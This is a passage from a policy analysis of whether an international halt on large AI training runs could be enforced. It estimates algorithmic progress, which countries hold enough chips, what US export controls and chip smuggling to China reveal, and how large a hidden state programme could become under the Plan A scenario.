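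Estimates that include some of those gains are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models on a common capability scale and relates their scores to training compute. Aaron Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, he found the least training compute any model had needed to reach it so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Anson Ho, who worked on several of these studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on 10-fold a year.

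| Estimate | Factor by which the requirement falls each year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, overall view | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are so wide because developers rarely publish their training compute, so a handful of models can determine the estimate. Scher's data imply that the compute needed to reach one score level falls twofold each year, while the compute needed to reach another falls 30,000-fold. A commenter who called the method unreliable still predicted a 13-fold fall over the following year. Fast progress is at least possible, since Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

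The price of using AI is a partial check on estimates of how fast training improves. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. These figures cover the cost of running a model, and training could be improving faster.

The rate that applies during a halt depends on whether a state is trying to match existing models or surpass them. Scher measured catching up, which includes the help that followers get from better models. A state that only wanted to match the last models made before a halt would have that help too. At a rate of 10, it would need only one year to make up a tenfold shortage of compute. The higher estimates are a poor forecast of how fast a covert programme could advance to a level nobody has reached, and the lower ones are a safer guide.

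### If companies keep selling chips

So far the state's compute has been held constant, but if the state can still buy chips, the same budget buys more each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Growth over a longer period is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, an average gain of nearly 50% a year. This growth multiplies *g*. The next table shows how long a state would wait if it could afford a tenth of the required compute today. The 6% in the middle column is Rahman's assumption for a strict halt.

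| Algorithmic progress | Chips no better value | 6% better value a year | 49% better value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 5.7 years | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |

If algorithms improve at the slower rate, continued chip sales would cut the wait in half. A government that also doubled its spending every year would need only about 1.5 years. Frontier companies have been increasing their spending faster than that, by about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

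But chips don't get cheaper every year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40%, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese sources reporting a smaller rise in China. Such a shortage could delay a small buyer by a year or two. A halt might ease it, because companies that could no longer train larger models would need fewer chips.

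### Fifteen countries over ten years

This projection extends the earlier table of fifteen countries into the future, assuming that a halt ends all chip sales and each country keeps the chips it has now. It counts a country as capable if its own companies and public bodies together probably have enough chips for a 100-day training run. Each cell gives the number of capable countries and, in brackets, the H100-equivalents the run would need by then.

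| Chips needed today | Algorithmic progress | Now | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.5 times a year | 4 | 7 (44,000) | 14 (13,000) | 15 (1,700) |
| 100,000 | 3 times a year | 4 | 14 (11,000) | 15 (410) | 15 (2) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 times a year | 2 | 2 (440,000) | 3 (130,000) | 14 (17,000) |
| 1,000,000 | 3 times a year | 2 | 4 (110,000) | 15 (4,100) | 15 (17) |

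The seven in the first row are the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and probably the United Arab Emirates, India and France. Russia is the last of the fifteen to qualify. The counts could easily be off by one or two, and the counts of 14 are more likely too high than too low, because the chip totals for countries such as Israel and Saudi Arabia are vague.

Fifteen is just the number of states in the table, which omits others such as Switzerland. When a run needs only 1,700 chips, many of the thirty-odd countries where public cloud companies have AI chips could probably manage it. When a run needs only two chips, counting capable states is no longer very useful.

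The slower rows also depend on states wanting to finish training quickly. Developers today rarely train one model for much longer than 100 days, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Rahman calculates that the longest run worth starting is now about 4.5 months. If a halt slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, chip improvement to 6% a year and spending growth to 3% a year, the longest run worth starting would be about two years (740 days).

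In 740 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations, not far below the total used to train Grok 4. A state with 13,500 chips could start on the first day of the halt and, without any progress in algorithms, finish the equivalent of a 100-day run on 100,000 chips about two years later. Fourteen of the fifteen countries probably have that many chips. Slower algorithmic progress therefore delays states that wait for better methods, but it does little to hinder a state that is willing to train for longer. Such a state risks discovery, because it has to keep the site secret for the whole two years.

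### Would a research ban slow progress?

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. They could enforce these by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which is easier because few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that won't let inspectors into its military data centres probably won't let them into a classified research programme either.

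A halt that limits large training runs might by itself slow algorithmic progress. In a second paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues argue that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. These were the move from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger runs. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas is really the effect of larger training runs, limiting those runs would slow it.

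The experiments were tiny, though, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating their results by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also credits much of the progress to better training data and doubts that either explanation accounts for all of it. Work on data would be hard to police, because people who clean up text or write practice problems for a model may look much like any other software team.

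A rate of 1.5 is therefore plausible, but a widely evaded ban could leave it nearer 3. If a ban held the rate to 1.2, a state with a tenth of the compute would have to wait 12.6 years. Koopmanschap and Barten study when enforcement fails but leave the effect of research bans to future work.

### Worn-out chips

Chip failures help a halt if nobody can replace the chips. Rahman counts one hardware failure of any kind per 50,000 hours of chip running time in Meta's Llama 3 run. If each failure destroyed a chip, a state would lose about 16% of its stock each year, roughly twice the loss from failures of the chips and their memory alone. That would lengthen the wait for a state with a tenth of the compute from 5.7 years to about 10 at the slower rate, but only from 2.1 to 2.5 at the faster one.

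Real losses should be much smaller, because many failures involve a cable, power supply or other part that a technician can replace. Parshall allows for about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips. Even if each of those repairs meant a lost chip, the wait at the slower rate would be 6.7 years. But the H100 came out in 2022, so nobody knows how well it works after ten years.

### AI that does the research

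The projection counts only chips, so it includes the Gulf states even though they are short of researchers. That probably overestimates them for the first year or two, but AI may soon make up for the shortage. Existing models would remain available under a halt, and a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month, so the researchers with the most choice evidently find them useful.

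AI systems doing research would not remove every limit. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of them could have trouble dividing up the work, coordinating it and combining the results.

Automated researchers would still weaken a research ban more than they would ease the shortage of talent. Inspectors can interview human researchers and notice when they disappear into a secret laboratory, but copies of a model running on a hidden server leave no such trace. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate the work. A state with such a system might have *g* closer to 3 while other states kept to 1.5.

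### Choosing the level

All of this assumes that governments know which capability to forbid, but Barnett thinks they don't. He also thinks nobody knows how many chips in how many countries would be too many, and he advises acting early. Scher and colleagues are similarly cautious about models trained with around 10²² FLOP, which have seemed harmless so far. New methods could make them dangerous, which is one reason to monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

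The proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000. Algorithms would take 6.3 years to make up that difference if they improved 3-fold a year, and 17 years if they improved 1.5-fold. Disagreement about where the danger starts therefore shifts the projected dates more than most of the other uncertainties do.

A limit in FLOP also has to fall over time to keep covering the same capability. A limit that started at 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² in 4.2 years at the faster rate or 11.4 years at the slower. Even then, a developer could make a permitted model more capable without further training by letting it work longer on each problem.

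Governments could try to limit capability directly, but the tests that measure it are unreliable. Stanford HAI cites a review that found that between 2% and 42% of the questions on widely used tests were invalid. A model also can't be tested until after it has been trained.

### The enforcement breaking point

As the requirement falls, more states can break a halt, and in smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks and look for the point at which each fails.

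- **Controlling monitored chips.** Inspectors can watch chips individually and cut the power to a site if in doubt, so this still works when a dangerous run needs few chips. It does cost more as the number of states and companies to watch increases.
- **Tracking new chips.** This also holds up well while so few factories make them. If much simpler chips became good enough, a state might eventually build a secret factory, but that would still be easier to find than a secret data centre.
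- **Finding hidden chips.** This fails first. Koopmanschap and Barten put the breaking point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and higher if the owner takes trouble to conceal the site.

By the formula, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would shrink to that size in 2.1 or 5.7 years, and one that takes a million would do so in 4.2 or 11.4 years. In the projection, the number of capable countries reaches fourteen at about the same times. Most of the fifteen countries would become able to break the halt at about the time when inspectors could no longer be confident of finding a site that was breaking it.

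The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. If they could reliably find sites a tenth of that size, they would gain another 2.1 years at the faster rate or 5.7 at the slower one. At the slower rate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 22 years, rather than eight, to shrink to the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Only a research ban that worked would therefore give the United States and China anything like the few decades that *Introducing Plan A* allows them.

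## Export controls as a test of keeping chips from a state

The ten-year projection assumed that a halt could end chip sales, leaving each country with only the chips it already had. The closest thing to a test of that assumption is the United States' attempt, since October 2022, to keep its best AI chips from China. China wanted the chips, could pay for them and had never agreed to go without them.

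### Four years of changing rules

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. They have changed about ten times, sometimes becoming tighter and sometimes looser.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to export the best AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the rule to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and to Chinese companies' branches abroad |
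| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | BIS restricts the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States allows the H20 again, and China then restricts imports of it |
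| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese companies' branches abroad still need licences |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies and withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The May 2026 guidance closed a gap that existing rules should have prevented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the licence requirement for branches abroad dated from 2023 and had stayed in force. But after the announcement of May 2025, chips could in practice reach those branches without a licence, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many did so over the following year. Data centres that already had such chips could go on using them.

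The United States licenses some sales of AI chips, such as the H200, to China. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but is about as fast, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. The January rule, in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a given chip to China to half of what American customers receive and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped".

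Few of the licensed chips have reached mainland companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 chips.

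American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips stored there have already passed the American controls. They remain in the warehouse only because the Chinese government wants its companies to use Chinese chips. If it changed its mind, it would have enough for six programmes of 100,000 chips each, all in one city it governs.

### How many chips smugglers delivered

Because nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number twice, once from the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and once from the chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

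The diversion estimate starts from indictments and news investigations published in 2024 and 2025, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of the total:

- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors accuse employees of this American server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a company that passed many of them on to China.
- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly newer chips and come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

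Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have arrived. But the list also omits smugglers who avoided attention. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about 25% of the diverted compute, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. It based the figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators who catch a repeat offender can work out their earlier offenses.

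A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China. That comes to about 192,000 H100-equivalents. If the reports are 80% accurate, 153,000 remain, and dividing by the detection rate gives

153,000 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The estimate would be 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 with a rate of 80%. Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each of these inputs at random from a range. Its median estimate for diversion was 530,000.

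The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* had each found around 70 to 100 sellers that year, and one seller described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that users import without a middleman. The median estimate is 700,000.

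Combining the two estimates, with more weight on diversion, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either estimate's alone, which is justified only if their errors are independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty may be a little wider.

China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by then. The next table adds the smuggled chips to that number.

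| Estimate | Smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's total | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | about 20% | 1.4% |
| Median | 660,000 | about 35% | 3.3% |
| High | 1,600,000 | about 57% | 7.9% |

An earlier estimate looks much lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper modelled two routes: shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and front companies that pose as cloud providers and order directly from server makers.

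Most of the difference comes from the extra year. Epoch AI's median for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. For 2024, the two are fairly close:

| Estimate for 2024 | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |

Epoch AI estimates 24% more chips than CNAS and counts each one as 24% more powerful on average. It assumes 83% of them were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67% and a larger share of older A100s. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though sellers may well exaggerate.

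Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is nearly three times what a 100,000-chip programme needs. But many companies bought the chips, often a few hundred at a time, so a government that wanted them for a single programme would have to collect them.

### China's own chips

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, manufactures them. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits with older equipment in repeated passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A 910C has about 80% of the rated speed of an H100, so 600,000 of them would be equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. Cambricon, a smaller competitor, reportedly planned 500,000 chips, many of them much weaker.

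Memory may prevent Huawei from meeting its target. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies bought in large quantities from South Korea until the December 2024 rule. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the main Chinese producer, to make about two million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 chips, or 200,000 H100-equivalents.

These are plans and forecasts from before the year began, so they support only a rough estimate of 200,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents for China's total output in 2026. That is only 1 to 2% of what the world will add this year, but a Chinese government that took all of it would have 100,000 H100-equivalents in two to six months without importing any finished chips.

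Some of Huawei's earlier AI chips used dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies that reached Huawei through companies that hid the final buyer. A 910C contains two dies, so these were enough for a million chips, or 800,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei could find memory for them all. This deception may therefore have supplied more computing power than all the smuggled chips. BIS has since made it harder for chip factories to accept such orders. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways a factory can show that an advanced processor is not an AI chip, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

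### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also train a model on chips in Malaysia or Singapore without moving them, which was legal for most of the period. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. It quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

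No good count of rented chips exists. The best hint is a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the lost sales would be 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or about as much compute as China has within its borders. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. It would be higher if it accounted for newer chips, which are cheaper for the same compute, and lower if it excluded buyers with no Chinese customers, whom the rule also affects. It also seems high given that all countries other than the United States and China have about 9 million H100-equivalents in total.

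The new rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS measures the amount by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. The limit is 12,000,000. For H100s, that is

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

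At the rate used for the size levels, 758 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 22 days and 10²⁷ FLOP in about 60 years. The limit would therefore stop a large training run but not a smaller one that would still break a strict halt. A customer could stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several unconnected places, but would then struggle to train one model on all of them.

Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. The rule came into force only on 19 November, so it is unknown how well it will work.

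Rented chips, like other foreign-owned chips, are of little use to a covert programme. But because companies can rent chips abroad, the number of chips in a country does not fully measure what its companies can train. A halt would have to bind Malaysia partly because Chinese customers rent chips there.

### How far the controls slowed China

In 2023 Nvidia said that China had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying that share, it would have had 4 to 5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It actually had about 1.9 million, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. Because the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, this shortfall puts China 10 to 12 months behind where it would have been.

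This comparison is crude because it leaves out rented chips, which would shorten the delay, and assumes that Beijing would have let its companies keep depending on an American supplier. Still, a delay of about a year fits the record of Chinese models, which trail American ones by four to nine months and were mostly trained on foreign chips. CNAS found that of 22 notable models with known hardware that were developed entirely in China by early 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

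Export controls failed to stop China from getting enough chips for a programme of 10,000 or 100,000. They may have mattered for a programme of a million, because China would sacrifice much less to run one if it had twice as many chips.

### Smugglers and the state

The people in Epoch AI's list of cases include server salespeople, cloud companies, a real-estate agent and a college student. Nobody accuses the Chinese government of running any of the schemes. But selling the controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers could advertise them online and speak to foreign journalists. They sold to companies that Beijing wanted to succeed.

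The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that the government could control a trade of this kind, since in 2026 it stopped large companies from importing chips they wanted and had American permission to buy. CNAS describes chips shipped in boxes labelled as tea or toys, which are harder to catch than declared shipments. But if the government had seriously wanted to end the trade, it could have begun by making it illegal.

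Tolerated chip smuggling blurs the line between a company acting alone and a state-backed programme. A company that trains on smuggled chips may have no government orders or public money, and its only official protection may be knowing that nobody will ask where the chips came from. Under a halt, a state could allow the same thing and deny responsibility. By the reasoning of the *Corfu Channel* case, a state that knowingly allowed such training would probably still breach the agreement, but other states would have to show that the government knew.

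The enforcing government had mixed motives too. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. When the Treasury Secretary complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. States in a halt would face the same temptation to overlook a breach to preserve good relations.

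BIS was also short of money. CNAS estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases made more than twice what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. It recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China, and rewards for people who report violations, both of which a halt could use.

### What a halt would change

China never agreed to the controls, so American inspectors had no right to enter its data centres, and Chinese companies that used smuggled chips broke no Chinese law. If China joined a halt, it would have duties of its own, and other states could check that it met them. Detection would also have more effect under a halt. Epoch AI points out that it is easier to discover that chips have gone missing than to intercept them. Under the export controls, the discovery that 50,000 chips were missing at Megaspeed did not bring them back. In a halt, inspectors would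 know from the same discovery how much compute to look for, and it might be enough to reopen the whole agreement.

The supply of chips would also be different under a halt. Nvidia and its competitors were selling millions of chips a year to the rest of the world while the export controls were in force, and smugglers needed only about 3% of them. Most of the large schemes ordered new servers through a respectable-looking front company. If the supplier countries stopped production, these companies would have nothing to order, and smugglers would have to get chips from people who already owned them. That would be slower, but perhaps not slow enough. A programme of 100,000 chips needs only 0.2% of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that will exist at the end of 2026, so a register of chips would have to be very accurate to rule out such a programme.

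Stopping chip production requires six governments. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan together control the designs, factories, memory and most of the essential machines. China is the sixth, because its own factories would otherwise keep making enough chips for a 100,000-chip programme every few months. The five countries that BIS named in November as likely places for smugglers to divert chips would bring the number to eleven. Only some of the eleven could run a large programme themselves, but a halt would need the others too because chips come from them or pass through them.

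Export controls can't show whether a group of suppliers would hold together. The United States acted largely alone at first and then pressured its allies, and bills before the Senate would still compel the Netherlands and Japan to match its restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. The United States also loosened its own rules when Nvidia lobbied for sales. A halt would require suppliers to give up far more revenue than these controls do, though none would have to fear losing the business to a competitor.

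### Could a smaller state do the same?

Price would not stop a rich state from buying smuggled chips. The table uses the cost per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case and Epoch AI's observation that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

| Size level (H100-equivalents) | Normal price | Smuggled price | Compared with the median smuggled to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $180 million | $270–350 million | 1.5% |
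| 100,000 | $1.8 billion | $2.7–3.5 billion | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | $18 billion | $27–35 billion | 150% |

One smuggling scheme can deliver the smallest amount. Epoch AI's list includes a case of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $250 million. A scheme the size of Supermicro or Megaspeed would supply the middle amount, but investigators uncovered both within about two years. Smugglers could obtain a million only on the highest estimate, which was for a country with a huge market.

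China had other advantages that a smaller state would lack. Dozens of sellers competed to supply hundreds of Chinese companies, so the loss of one scheme did not end the trade, and no single purchase revealed much about what the government was doing. A small country with one real customer has neither protection. China could also make chips itself, and its importance to American trade helped it get the controls loosened. Singapore or Israel could do little if the supplier countries agreed to refuse them chips.

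Russia is the closest example of a state being denied chips. The United States and its allies have restricted chip exports to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but traders in other countries have kept supplying it with ordinary chips. Even so, Russia probably has fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The war has taken money and engineers that an AI programme would need, so the low number may reflect weak demand as much as good enforcement.

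For now, most smaller states have no reason to smuggle chips, because they can order them from Nvidia. Any that did not trust a future halt could buy chips legally, at the normal price, before it began. Once the halt began, the most useful help would come from a larger state with chips to spare. If China stayed outside the halt, or joined and kept its chip factories running, it could supply Russia with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which its factories could make in five days to three weeks.

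## Estimates of how large a hidden programme could be

A state that joins a halt can cheat without smuggling anything, by declaring fewer chips than it has. It is hard to study how many chips a state could hide this way, because undetected programmes provide no data. Researchers have instead estimated how many chips could go missing from the records, the smallest site that satellites can detect, and how much electricity use would reveal a site.

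### The Plan A estimate

The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States begins, and that the United States enforces the deal competently. On those assumptions, it estimates that China could start the deal with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute hidden (an 80% interval), without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a breach. The United States could still have strong suspicions. For example, Nvidia's failure to find 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips did not by itself prove where they had gone.

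The median estimate is that China could gather about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a hidden programme. The chance of later detection is calculated separately. The scenario itself follows a smaller programme of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. The table converts these figures into shares of the world total and applies the same shares to the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that will exist at the end of 2026.

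| Share of world compute | In the scenario | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end) | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.25% (programme in the scenario) | 500,000 | 125,000 |
| 0.75% (median) | 1.5 million | 375,000 |
| 1.4% (high end) | 2.8 million | 700,000 |

Astral Codex Ten uses a hidden share of 1.5% of chips, just above the high end, and treats the other 98.5% as traceable. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

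Chip smuggling suggests that the range may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, about 3.3% of the world's stock at the end of that year. Even its low estimate of 290,000 is 1.4%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the smuggling lasted more than a year, the chips went to many separate companies, and the United States was enforcing its export controls with too little money and mixed motives. But a government that enforced a halt no better could not safely treat 1.4% as the high end.

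### Why the authors expect a slow programme

Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden programme would need "somewhere north of a decade" to give China a decisive advantage. A reader of *AI 2040* was baffled that it would take more than ten years to do one year's work, since the deal takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. Plan A also makes AI research public, which would help any state that cheated.

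An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert programme would have far less of it. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, so a covert programme with 500,000 would have about 0.5% of that amount.

How much that would slow it down depends on a rule of thumb. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes the final, self-accelerating stretch of AI progress about five times faster. Applied in reverse to a programme with 200 times less compute, the rule gives

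5^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 41

A year's work would take about 41 years. It would take 19 years with 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 12 with 2.8 million, the high end of the range. This is a crude use of the rule, since a programme that could copy published research would go faster. The reader took the scenario to mean that the Chinese programme would succeed in about 2044.

Plan A also lets the monitored data centres keep growing. Forethought estimates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the hidden programme got no new chips, its share of the world's compute would fall from 0.25% to 0.0025% by 2033. But the same growth makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought calculates that the final stretch of progress would then happen 25 times faster in 2033, and about 600 times faster in 2040, than if compute had stayed at its 2030 level.

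A breakthrough in methods could also undermine the estimate. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked whether the model accounts for a hidden team that finds a new, more brain-like design. The commenter noted that a fictional company in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to create its most advanced system. At the rate used for the size levels, 500,000 H100-equivalents would take 3.7 years to perform that many operations, and 1.5 million would take 1.2 years. The reply was that sudden improvements requiring far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A makes them more likely. That is reasonable for any one year, but even a 3% annual chance would mean a 26% chance over a decade.

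The authors had different intuitions about covert programmes while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They think a programme of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be detected. They are more confident that none would remain by 2040, when the scenario has working lie detectors and better ways to monitor data centres. They also expect covert programmes to be much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to speed up its own development.

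Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a deal would still require trust. Each side would have to trust the other's initial declaration of its compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. The initial declaration matters most here, because the range of 0.1% to 1.4% is an estimate of how false China's declaration could be.

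### The same programme under a halt

The decade in Plan A is the time a hidden programme would need to overtake countries that are still developing AI under inspection. Under a halt, the programme would only have to pass a fixed limit. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and 10²⁷ FLOP in about 33 days.

When a commenter proposed dismantling the chip industry instead, one *AI 2040* author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage in Plan A but might bring more under a full shutdown. The author described a scenario in 2040 in which talks on restarting AI development are still dragging on. The hidden programme has cut the compute it needs 10- to 100-fold since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. Reducing compute needs that much over ten years would take an improvement of only 1.26- to 1.58-fold a year, about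 the rate that Rahman and Parshall assume for a strict halt. The author thought it was not obvious how such a case would go.

The commenter was less worried, and gave several reasons:

- Spies would probably find the programme (the commenter put the chance at over 70%), and other countries would then bomb it.
- Most of the chips would break after about five years.
- Only the United States or China could hide 100,000 chips, and by then both would be too afraid of AI to try.

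The 70% figure is a guess, and the five-year figure is probably too pessimistic about how long the chips would last. Even if every repair Parshall allows for meant a lost chip, 72% of the chips would still work after five years. Another commenter pointed out that a government afraid of AI would want a lower limit but could still gain by secretly exceeding it.

### Chips without a known owner

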